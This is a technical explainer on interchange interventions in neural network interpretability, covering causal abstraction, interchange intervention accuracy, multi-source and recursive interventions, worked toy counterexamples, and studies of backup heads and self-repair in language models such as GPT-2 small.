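# Multi-source and recursive interchange interventions in neural networks

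## Interchange interventions and the claim they test

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on one input, but sets some of its activations (the numbers its internal units compute on the way to an answer) to the values they take on a different input, and then observes the output. The technique is also called activation patching. Researchers use it mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks implement.

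Anyone who has a neural network's weights can follow every multiplication from input to output but, as a tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab describes, they can't tell from this whether the network will cope with an unfamiliar kind of input or is safe to deploy. To judge that, we would like a short algorithm that people can understand and some evidence that the network runs it. Matching outputs are weak evidence, because many different algorithms compute the same function. Interchange interventions provide stronger evidence by testing the intermediate steps.

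The simplest interchange intervention replaces one part of a network's activations with the values that part takes on another input. A multi-source intervention replaces several parts at once, each with values from a separate input. A recursive intervention takes its replacement values from a run in which the experimenter has already intervened. Both extensions exist because of the claim that the simplest version is meant to test.

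### Networks and algorithms as causal models

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a common format. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses causal models. A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for computing each variable's value from those of other variables. Input variables depend on no other variables, output variables have no variables depending on them, and the rest are intermediate. If the rules contain no loops, applying them in order to an input gives exactly one value for every variable.

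A feed-forward network fits this description. Each neuron is a variable whose values are real numbers, and its rule is a weighted sum of earlier neurons followed by a nonlinear function. A small algorithm also fits, but its variables have readable values, such as True or 9. The high-level model is the algorithm that someone claims a network implements.

The standard example is a task by the name of hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and False otherwise. With shapes as the objects, (triangle, triangle, square, square) gets True, and so does (triangle, square, triangle, square), while (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) gets False. The task comes from psychology, where, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural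 Representations*, note, it has long served as a test of relational reasoning. It is convenient here because the obvious algorithm has exactly two intermediate steps. Writing $X_1,\dots,X_4$ for the four objects, the high-level model is

$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Y_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2],$$

where each bracket is True if the equation inside it holds and False if not. $Y_1$ records whether the first pair is equal, $Y_2$ whether the second pair is, and $Z$ is the answer.

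Intervening on a causal model means replacing a variable's rule with a constant. The variables that depend on it are then recomputed, and the ones it depends on keep their values. On the input (triangle, triangle, square, square), $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Z$ are all True. Fixing $Y_1$ to False makes $Z$ False, even though the first two objects still match.

A claim that a network implements this model also has to specify where in the network $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are. That is the job of an alignment. It assigns to each high-level variable its own part of the network's activations, and it supplies a translation from the values of that part to the values of the variable. Leftover activations belong to no variable. Geiger and colleagues build a small network for hierarchical equality by hand, which makes its alignment easy to state. Eight input neurons encode the four shapes, two neurons per shape. The first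 hidden layer also has eight neurons, of which the first four go with $Y_1$ and the last four with $Y_2$. $Z$ goes with the two output neurons and is True when the first exceeds the second. (In trained networks the relevant part is often a set of directions in an activation vector, found with a learned rotation, and not a set of whole neurons.)

The task supplies the translations for inputs and outputs, but the experimenter has to construct those for the intermediate variables, since nobody knows in advance what a given setting of four hidden neurons stands for. The usual convention is to run the network on an input, take the activations in the part for $Y_1$, and let them stand for the value $Y_1$ has on that input in the high-level model. Activations that no input produces get no translation. The convention fails if two inputs produce identical activations in that part but $Y_1$ is True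 for one and False for the other. The claimed match is then false, and the experimenter can reject it without running any interventions.

### One swap, step by step

The convention explains why the inserted values come from a second run. An experimenter could set a hidden neuron to 7.3, but if no input produces 7.3 there, no value of $Y_1$ corresponds to it and there is no high-level result to compare with the network's output. When the inserted value comes from a real input, that input and the high-level model determine the corresponding value of $Y_1$. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) presents this case for interchange interventions.

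An interchange intervention uses two inputs. The experimenter runs the intervened network on the base input and reads the output. The source input serves only to produce the activations to insert. The Stanford AI Lab tutorial works through an example with a network that adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum $S_1$, then adds the third, and that a hidden unit $L_3$ holds $S_1$. The test uses [1, 3, 5] as the base input and [4, 5, 6] as the source input.

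1. Run the network on the source input and store the activation at $L_3$.
2. Run the network on the base input. When the computation reaches $L_3$, overwrite its activation with the stored one and let the rest of the run continue from there.
3. Carry out the matching intervention on the high-level model. On the source input $S_1$ is 4 + 5 = 9. Put this 9 into the base computation in place of 1 + 3 = 4, and the result is 9 + 5 = 14. This is the predicted output.
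4. Compare the network's output with the predicted output.

If the network outputs 14, that is some evidence that $L_3$ plays the role of $S_1$. An output of 9, the ordinary answer for the base input, would suggest that $L_3$ makes no difference to the sum. An output of 15, the ordinary answer for the source input, would suggest that $L_3$ carries the third number as well as the first two.

This is a single-variable swap: one high-level variable, one source. For hierarchical equality, take (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base input and (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) as the source input, and swap $Y_2$. In the high-level model the values are these:

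| Run | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | True | False | False |
| Source input | False | True | False |
| Base input with $Y_2$ from the source | True | True | True |

These two inputs are useful because the ordinary answer is False for both, yet the predicted output after the intervention is True. A network that is insensitive to the inserted activations will output False, and so will one in which those activations already carry the source's final answer. To output True for the right reason, the network has to combine the base's first pair with the source's second pair. (Swapping $Y_1$ between the same two inputs also predicts True, because both variables are then False.) However, one success is weak evidence, because the output has only two possible values and a network that the insertion has merely disrupted could output True by chance.

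### Interchange intervention accuracy

Experimenters therefore run many swaps and report the share that come out as predicted. This is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a single high-level variable $Y$ and a set $D$ of pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{Y\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{Y\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

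$N_{Y\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer on $b$ when the part for $Y$ is set to the activations it has on $s$. $H_{Y\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the predicted output, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. If every source is the same input as its base, the swaps change nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy, at least when the high-level model solves the task.

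Ordinary accuracy and IIA can come apart even in a tiny network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example for logical conjunction, where the answer is True only if both inputs are. The high-level model has a variable $V_1$ that copies the first input, a variable $V_2$ that copies the second, and an output that is True when both variables are. The network, with 1 for True and 0 for False, has two hidden units,

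$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2,$$

and it outputs True when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. Now align $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$, and swap $V_1$ with (False, True) as the base input and (True, False) as the source input. The predicted output is True, since $V_1$ is True on the source and $V_2$ is True on the base. In the network, $h_1$ is 0.45 on the source and $h_2$ is 0.5 on the base. They sum to 0.95, and the output is False.

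Some swaps fail because of the two small weights of 0.05. On the input (True, True), each hidden unit gets a small contribution from the other unit's input, which lifts its total to 1.05 and over the threshold. The swap removes that contribution. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables, and six of the resulting 32 swaps fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Training the network for one step on one of the failing swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing its answers on any of the four inputs. That step changed the network's internal structure, and only the interventions reveal the change.

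With four inputs, it is easy to run every pair. Realistic tasks have far too many pairs, so experimenters sample them, and a published IIA is an estimate that depends on the sample. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) therefore treat a high IIA as support for a proposed match on the evaluated pairs, not as proof that the high-level model is true of the network.

A high score also means little if the high-level model is too crude to fail the test. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it added three numbers perfectly, and then tested several high-level models at each layer. Up to layer 4, models that keep the three numbers separate did well. Between layers 4 and 11, models with a partial sum, such as the first two numbers added together, reached only middling IIA. By layer 11, only the model whose single intermediate variable is the complete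 sum still fitted. But this model scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where no addition had yet happened. Its predicted output is always the source's ordinary answer, and any part of the activations large enough to carry all the relevant information about the input will produce that answer.

### The claim under test

What a good IIA is supposed to support is a claim about the whole high-level model. Its formal name is constructive abstraction. Let $\tau$ be the translation that the alignment provides, from the network's activations to high-level values. The high-level model $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the alignment can translate,

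$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

To compute the left side of the equation, one intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result into the terms of the high-level model. To compute the right side, one translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the high-level model. The claim is that the two results are always equal. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests this equality only for the output.

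"Every" intervention $i$ in the definition includes interventions on several variables at once. The alignment can translate any intervention that sets the complete parts belonging to one or more high-level variables. For hierarchical equality, that means interventions on $Y_1$ alone, on $Y_2$ alone, and on both together. When both change, their values can come from different source inputs, so the formal definition of an interchange intervention allows a list of sources, one for each variable or group of variables. Claiming that a network implements the hierarchical equality algorithm therefore means claiming that it responds to all of these interventions as the algorithm does.

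The IIA formula above is narrower because it covers only one variable and one source per swap. In the 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues explicitly reduce the high-level model before testing a variable, so that the variable is the only intermediate step and the rules around it absorb all the others. A perfect score over all pairs of inputs then establishes the claim for the reduced model. For hierarchical equality, an experimenter can obtain two such results, one for a model with only $Y_1$ and one for a model with only $Y_2$, but the intended algorithm contains both variables.

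The theory defines what has to hold across all translatable interventions, but, as Pîslar and colleagues observe, it does not specify which of them an experimenter should evaluate. Experimenters cannot run them all except on very small networks, so they have to choose. They must decide whether enough successful swaps of $Y_1$ and of $Y_2$ separately would support the claim about the full model, or whether some interventions must set both variables.

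## What swapping one variable at a time leaves untested

When an experimenter swaps only $Y_1$ or only $Y_2$ in the hierarchical equality network, the other variable always keeps its value from the base input, as do the activations that the alignment assigns to no variable. These swaps can still test combinations that occur in neither input. After a swap of $Y_1$, for example, the correct output depends on the source's first pair and the base's second pair, which may not appear together in either input. Over all pairs of inputs, separate swaps produce all four combinations of True and False for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$.

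With (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base input, $Y_1$ is True and $Y_2$ is False. Changing one variable can produce (False, False) or (True, True), but producing (False, True) requires changing both. A single swap on a different base can also produce (False, True), but the activations left unswapped then come from that other base. Single-variable swaps therefore cannot show how the network behaves when both variables differ from their base values, or establish that $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ together determine the output regardless of what else the base contributes.

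The claim that a network implements the algorithm covers these cases, and Geiger and colleagues supply code that verifies them for their hand-built network. Small counterexamples show that a network can pass every single-swap test and still fail a joint one, so the joint tests are necessary.

### Three small counterexamples

The three networks below are toy examples, small enough to check by hand, and don't come from any published study. The input is two independent bits, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct answer $Z$ is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if not. Each network answers all four possible inputs correctly and has one part aligned with $Y_1$ and another aligned with $Y_2$. A network may also have a side route, meaning activations outside both parts that carry information from the base input to the output.

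An experimenter can run single-variable swaps and two further tests. A joint swap sets both parts from the same source. A two-source intervention, the simplest multi-source case, sets the part for $Y_1$ from one source and the part for $Y_2$ from another. Here $b$ is the base and $s$ and $t$ are the sources, with subscripts for their bits. Running every combination, with repeats allowed, takes 32 single swaps (16 pairs of inputs for each of two variables), 16 joint swaps and 64 two-source interventions.

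Network 1 has a side route that carries the base's own bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the bits in the two parts when the network computes its output. The network outputs the correct answer for $u_1$ and $u_2$ unless both bits differ from the base's ($u_1 \neq b_1$ and $u_2 \neq b_2$), in which case it outputs the opposite. For example, when the base is (1, 1) and (0, 0) is inserted, the predicted output is 1 but the network outputs 0.

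The exception applies only when both parts differ from their base values. A single swap leaves one part at its base value, so all 32 single swaps succeed. In a joint swap from one source, both parts differ for one source in four, so 12 of 16 swaps succeed. With two sources, $s_1$ differs from $b_1$ half the time and $t_2$ differs from $b_2$ half the time, so both differ in a quarter of the cases and 48 of 64 swaps succeed.

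Network 2 works out the final answer early and stores it in the part aligned with $Y_1$. The output copies this answer and reads nothing else. (On its own, that would fail the check on translations from the previous section, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) would produce identical activations in a part where $Y_1$ has to be 0 for one and 1 for the other. So let each part also hold its proper bit, which nothing downstream reads.)

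Swapping $Y_1$ makes the network output $[s_1 = s_2]$, but the predicted output is $[s_1 = b_2]$. The two agree only when $s_2 = b_2$, which is half the time. Swapping $Y_2$ leaves the output at $[b_1 = b_2]$, but the prediction is $[b_1 = s_2]$, so they again agree half the time. When both variables are swapped from one source, the network outputs $[s_1 = s_2]$, as predicted, and the score is perfect. With two sources, the prediction is $[s_1 = t_2]$, and the score falls to one half.

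Network 3 tags the contents of each part with the input they came from, and a side route carries the tag of the base. The output is correct unless the three tags are all different. A single swap and a joint swap from one source each involve only two inputs, so neither can trigger the error. Of the 64 two-source interventions, $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ use three different inputs and fail, while the other 40 succeed. If an experimenter never repeated an input within a two-source intervention, every intervention would fail.

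| Network | Single-variable swaps | Joint swaps from one source | Two-source interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Errs when both bits depart from the base | 32/32 = 100% | 12/16 = 75% | 48/64 = 75% |
| 2. Keeps the final answer in the part for $Y_1$ | 16/32 = 50% | 16/16 = 100% | 32/64 = 50% |
| 3. Errs when three different inputs mix | 32/32 = 100% | 16/16 = 100% | 40/64 = 62.5% |

In a joint swap from one source, the predicted output is always the source's ordinary answer, so the test checks whether the two parts together carry everything that determines the output. Network 1 fails because of the side route. Network 2 passes because the result doesn't depend on how the information is divided between the parts, much as the complete-sum model of Pîslar and colleagues passed at every layer of GPT-2 small. Single swaps reveal the mistaken division in Network 2, but Network 3 fails only under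 two-source interventions.

On four inputs, the two-source interventions include the other two tests as special cases. If $t$ is the base, only $Y_1$ changes, and if $s$ and $t$ are the same input, the intervention is a joint swap from one source. With thousands of inputs, random draws would almost never repeat an input, so a sample of two-source interventions would contain hardly any single swaps. The experimenter would have to run those separately.

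### Errors that need several variables to depart together

The Network 1 example extends to any number of variables. Suppose a high-level model has $m$ variables, none computed from another, and a network errs only when all $m$ inserted values differ from the base's own. An intervention on fewer than $m$ variables leaves at least one at its base value, so the network passes every swap of up to $m-1$ variables but still fails when all $m$ change. If the variables are independent fair bits, each with its own source, the error shows up in one out of $2^m$ interventions on all of them. That is a quarter for $m = 2$ but fewer than one in a thousand for $m = 10$, so a random sample can easily miss it.

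For Network 3, we also need to track how many different inputs contribute to the state. An intervention that mixes fewer than $k$ different inputs cannot detect an error that needs $k$ of them, no matter how many variables it sets.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove an identity that makes the same point about the sizes of effects. Let $F(\emptyset)$ be a network's output on the base, as a number, and $F(C)$ its output after an experimenter patches all the components in a set $C$. Then

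$$F(\emptyset) - F(C) = \sum_{A \in C}\big[F(\emptyset) - F(A)\big] + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T).$$

The first sum adds up the effects of patching each component alone. The second has an interaction term $I(T)$ for every pair, every triple and every larger subset. For a pair it is

$$I(A,B) = F(A) + F(B) - F(\emptyset) - F(A,B).$$

The last term in this formula is the result of the joint intervention. Likewise, for a larger set $T$, $I(T)$ includes the term $F(T)$, so measurements on smaller sets cannot determine $I(T)$.

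The equality algorithm has an interaction that a faithful network must reproduce. On the base (1, 1), the answer is 1. Changing either bit alone gives 0, so each single effect is 1. Changing both gives 1 again, so the joint effect is 0 and the interaction is $0 - 2 = -2$. In Network 1, the single effects are also 1, but changing both bits gives 0, so the joint effect is 1 and the interaction is $1 - 2 = -1$. The high-level model predicts the size of the interaction, and only a joint intervention can test whether the network matches it.

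Measuring one swap at a time would be enough if effects simply added. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effects of one component and the rest of the network do not interact if everything downstream is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the relevant range, and interact very little if the two inputs barely change the activations. Effects also add in most of the artificial transformers that researchers use to check their tools. Tracr, a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights, keeps each program variable in its own directions. In 99 of 129 such compiled programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Those programs therefore barely test whether an interpretability method can handle interactions. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, carries information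 around each component by design. The side route in Network 1 is a simple version of this.

Intervening on more variables at once does not test combinations of input values that are missing from the data. Suppose a network receives two bits that are equal in all the available data, copies the first to a hidden unit and outputs it. A high-level model whose intermediate variable copies the second bit instead will pass every swap of the hidden unit, because the two bits agree on every base and source input. Interchange interventions set intermediate variables and leave the inputs unchanged, so only an input with unequal bits would reveal the mistake.

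### Testing that a connection is absent

A high-level model also makes claims through the arrows it leaves out. In a chain $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Z$, the first variable affects the answer only through the second. Consider an algorithm that adds four numbers step by step:

$$Y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad Y_2 = Y_1 + x_3, \qquad Z = Y_2 + x_4.$$

On the base [1, 2, 3, 4], $Y_1$ is 3, $Y_2$ is 6 and $Z$ is 10. One source supplies $Y_1 = 9$ and another supplies $Y_2 = 20$. Setting $Y_1$ alone should give 9 + 3 + 4 = 16, because the model recomputes $Y_2$ from it. Setting $Y_2$ alone should give 20 + 4 = 24. Setting both should also give 24, because $Y_1$ affects $Z$ only through $Y_2$, which is now fixed at 20.

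Now suppose the network has such a route. The network takes half of its running total from the part for $Y_2$ and the other half from $Y_1 + x_3$, which it computes separately. On ordinary inputs the two values are equal and the sum is correct. With $Y_1$ set to 9, both halves use the new value and the output is 16, as predicted. With $Y_2$ set to 20, the running total is half of 20 plus half of 6, or 13, and the output is 17 instead of 24.

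That failure shows that something is wrong with the claim, but not what. The part for $Y_2$ might be missing some directions, or any leftover activation might be affecting the output. If the experimenter also sets $Y_1$ to 9, the running total becomes 10 + 6 = 16 and the output rises from 17 to 20. The two interventions differ only in the inserted value of $Y_1$, so $Y_1$ must affect the output by a route that bypasses $Y_2$.

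Under the definition of a direct connection that Geiger and colleagues use, one variable is a parent of another if changing the first changes the second for some fixed setting of all the remaining variables. A single swap of $Y_1$ cannot test this, because $Y_2$ changes with it. Single swaps of $Y_2$ on two different bases do vary $Y_1$ while $Y_2$ stays fixed, but they also vary everything else about the base. One setting at which the output changes is enough to prove a connection, but ruling one out means showing that the output does not change at any setting. In a larger model, testing for a connection may require fixing many variables at once.

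Single swaps cannot detect some direct routes. Suppose the extra route acts only when $Y_1$ differs from its base value and $Y_2$ differs from $Y_1 + x_3$. If the experimenter sets only $Y_1$, the network recomputes $Y_2$ as $Y_1 + x_3$, so the second condition fails. Setting only $Y_2$ leaves $Y_1$ at its base value, so the first condition fails. Both conditions hold only when the experimenter sets both variables. This is the order-two error described earlier, except that in a chain a variable departs when it differs from the value its own rule would compute.

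### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of such joint effects in a trained network comes from experiments that switch components off. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small handles indirect objects. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper measures performance by the logit difference, the raw score for the correct name minus the raw score for the other name, which averaged 3.56.

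Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Three of these, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. The researchers knocked out all three by replacing their activations with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search in the damaged model and found eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, that now directly influenced the answer. Four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers, and the rest attended to the names in other ways.

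The same study found a cruder example in the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Knocking out any single MLP after the first left the model still good at the task, but knocking out all of those MLPs together made it unable to do the task.

An average activation comes from no single input, so it has no counterpart in a high-level model and these knockouts are not interchange interventions. They show, however, that the effect of a group can be far from the sum of its members' effects. Wang and colleagues explain this with a model that has two identical circuits and combines their results with an OR. Removing either circuit has no effect, and an explanation that mentions only one of them will match the model's ordinary behaviour perfectly. They therefore require a proposed circuit and the full model to behave similarly whichever subset of the circuit is knocked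 out. The 26 heads have over 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. They found only small discrepancies when they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads. A greedy search, which added components one at a time to maximize the discrepancy, found subsets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the connections of this circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates. When both inputs to an OR gate are active, removing one has no effect unless the other is removed too. Removing either input to an AND gate has the full effect, so removing the second adds nothing. The separate effects add up to the joint effect only for an ADDER gate. The OR gates mostly joined functions in nearby layers, whereas the AND gates almost always combined inputs from heads with different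 functions.

Two studies from 2026 re-examined the backup heads with better measurements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. When the name movers were removed but the backups were held at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, so the change in the backups had been offsetting some of the damage.

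Gong and colleagues also prove a version of the order-two argument for removals. They construct a network in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activations, gradients and effect when removed alone, so no score that uses only this information can distinguish them. Once the primary component is removed, however, removing the backup changes the output and removing the irrelevant component does not. Their method therefore ranks heads by how much their effect grows after the primary set is removed. In GPT-2 small, it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that works on the intact model. The researcher still has to know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the method's figure dropped to about 40%.

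Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the averages with activations from actual prompts, the counterparts with three unrelated names, so their joint patches are joint swaps from one source. Their results complicate the original account. Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, three have almost the same effect whether the name movers are present or not, with interactions of at most 0.02, so by this measure they do not act as backups. The effect of the fourth, head 6 in layer 10, grows by only 0.10 when the name movers are knocked out. Head 2 in layer 10 resembles the name movers less but best fits the description of a backup, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. Another of the eight, head 2 in layer 11, lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 after the knockout. These results need not conflict with the finding of Gong and colleagues, who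 froze the eight backups as a group, because a few heads can account for most of the change in a group.

Larger groups interact even more strongly. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone. The interaction between the two groups, which can't be inferred from the first two results, is $-2.52$. The heads outside the circuit therefore help the model when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched. In 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, patching all the heads did less harm than patching only the circuit.

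### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours networks with spare components. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's top answer. In their examples, an attention layer shortly after the replaced one increased its contribution, partly compensating for the replaced layer. They called this the Hydra effect; the more general term is self-repair. They could not tell whether the later layer only corrects the final scores or also supplies the missing information to the rest of the network, and they concluded that finding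 out would require removing several components at once.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so removing one of these heads still changed the output by a small but noticeable amount.

Self-repair may not involve any component switching on. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attributed 39% of the self-repair after the loss of GPT-2 small's name movers to two heads that normally work against the correct answer. These heads suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the model predicts the correct name less strongly, so the two heads suppress it less and the answer partly recovers.

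Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair works this way in general. They gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps from their value on a statement to their value on its opposite, and at each step they measured the contribution of components further downstream. A dormant backup should stay flat and then rise at some threshold. What they found instead was close to a straight line. With $\lambda$ running from 1 (the neuron's ordinary value) to $-1$ (its value on the opposite statement), the contribution of a component $r$ was

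$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the values in between well. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope gains as the core signal weakens, and its coupling to that signal already works against the verdict in the intact model. The head in layer 11 that goes from $-0.36$ to 0.24 fits this account well. The head in layer 10 that goes from 0.05 to 0.31 looks more like a backup in the original sense, though two measurements are too few to distinguish a line from a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that had a readable connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere.

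If Ahmad and colleagues are right, repair is a fixed property of the weights, and an experimenter could in principle estimate it from small changes to one neuron. But in the three models with two core neurons, changing both neurons moved the downstream components more than changing either alone, and for small changes the effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. They attribute the excess to the signal that one core neuron keeps carrying when the experimenter intervenes on only the other.

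## Setting several variables from several source inputs

The joint experiments on GPT-2 small replaced activations with either averages or values from one counterpart prompt. A multi-source intervention instead takes the values for each part from its own source input and everything else from the base input.

### Definition and procedure

Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, extended interchange interventions to several sources. Their paper is the first version of *Causal Abstraction*, the 2025 paper that supplied the formal definitions above, and the later version has the simpler definition. Take source inputs $s_1,\dots,s_k$ and sets of activations $T_1,\dots,T_k$, the targets, no two of which overlap. For a network $N$, the interchange intervention is

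$$\bigcup_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{Proj}_{T_j}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(N_{s_j})\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Solve}(N_{s_j})$ is the full list of activations when the network runs on $s_j$, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{T_j}$ keeps only those in $T_j$. The union joins the $k$ shorter lists into a single list of activations and the values to give them. The experimenter can apply this list to any base input.

With $k = 1$, the definition covers both single-variable swaps and joint swaps from one source, depending on how many variables the target includes.

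To test a high-level model, the experimenter uses as targets the complete parts that the alignment assigns to its variables.

1. Choose a base input $b$, the variables $Y_1,\dots,Y_k$ to set, and a source input $s_j$ for each of them.
2. Run the network on each source without changing anything. From the run on $s_j$, store only the activations in the part for $Y_j$.
3. Run the network on $b$. Whenever the computation reaches one of the chosen parts, overwrite it with the stored activations, and let the network compute everything else as usual.
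4. Run the high-level model on each source and note the value of $Y_j$ on $s_j$. Then run the high-level model on $b$ with every $Y_j$ fixed at the value noted for it. The answer is the predicted output.
5. Compare the network's output with the predicted output.

The comparison does not use the network's answers on the sources, but recording them helps identify cases where the predicted output differs from the answers on the base and on every source. In those cases, a network that repeats one of those answers will fail the test.

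Interchange intervention accuracy extends directly to several sources as the share of tested combinations $(b,s_1,\dots,s_k)$ on which the two outputs agree. The 2023 definition averages uniformly over all the available interventions, while the 2025 definition allows any probability distribution over them. For hierarchical equality with three shapes, for example, more than 97% of the possible choices of inputs belong to interventions that set both variables, so single-variable swaps hardly affect a uniform average. It is better to report accuracy separately for the two kinds of intervention.

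The targets must not overlap. If a neuron belonged to both $T_1$ and $T_2$, the intervention would have to set it to both its value on $s_1$ and its value on $s_2$, which is possible only if the two values are equal. An alignment prevents overlap by giving each high-level variable its own part. Code may not prevent it. If a program writes two overlapping sets one after the other, it will usually keep the second value without warning, and some of the activations for $Y_1$ will come from the wrong source.

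Non-overlapping targets can still affect one another, since one may lie upstream of another. In that case the inserted values of the downstream target override whatever would have flowed into it. Consider a high-level model in which $Y_1$ affects the answer both directly and through $Y_2$:

$$Y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad Y_2 = Y_1 \times x_3, \qquad Z = Y_1 + Y_2.$$

On the base [1, 2, 4], $Y_1$ is 3, $Y_2$ is 12 and $Z$ is 15. The source [4, 5, 1] supplies $Y_1 = 9$. If the experimenter sets only $Y_1$, the model recomputes $Y_2$ as 9 × 4 = 36, and $Z$ is 45. If the experimenter also takes $Y_2$ from a second source, [1, 1, 10], where it is 2 × 10 = 20, then $Z$ is 9 + 20 = 29. The inserted 9 still affects $Z$ directly, but no longer affects it through $Y_2$.

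The 20 comes from an unmodified run on the second source, in which $Y_1$ was 2. An experimenter might instead want $Y_2$ to combine the inserted 9 with the second source's 10. She would then have to insert the 9 into the second source run, store the resulting 90, and insert the 90 into the base run. This is a recursive intervention.

The same overriding happens in transformers. If an experimenter overwrites the whole residual stream at one token position, first at layer 5 and then at layer 10, the second insertion erases the first at that position. The first insertion can affect the output only through information that attention heads copied to other positions between the two layers.

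### From one source to several

The first interchange interventions used one base and one source. Geiger and colleagues describe an early use from 2020 on a version of the language model BERT that judges how two sentences are related in meaning. The experiments showed that the network represents whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". In 2021 the same line of work connected the technique to the theory of causal abstraction.

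The formula Geiger and colleagues gave in 2022 could already set any collection of activations, but only using values from a single source input. According to the January 2023 paper, this is why the existing theory covered only high-level models with a single intermediate variable.

As the toy networks showed, a joint swap from one source cannot test whether each part holds its own variable. With a second source, the experimenter can change one inserted value and keep the other the same.

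The 2023 definition put the base input into the same list as the inserted activations. The 2025 version separates them, so an interchange intervention is only the set of inserted values. This makes it easy to apply one interchange intervention to the source run of another, as the 2025 definition of recursive interventions does.

A more recent formulation comes from Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, who restate the theory in terms of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. They treat an intervention with $n$ sources as a query that takes $n+1$ inputs: the base and the $n$ sources. Once the experimenter has decided which variables to set, the query is an ordinary function. Let $Q_N$ be this function for the network and $Q_H$ the function for the high-level model. With $\tau$ as the translation, the requirement is

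$$\tau\big(Q_N(b,s_1,\dots,s_n)\big) = Q_H\big(\tau(b),\tau(s_1),\dots,\tau(s_n)\big).$$

With $n = 0$, this just requires the two to agree on ordinary inputs.

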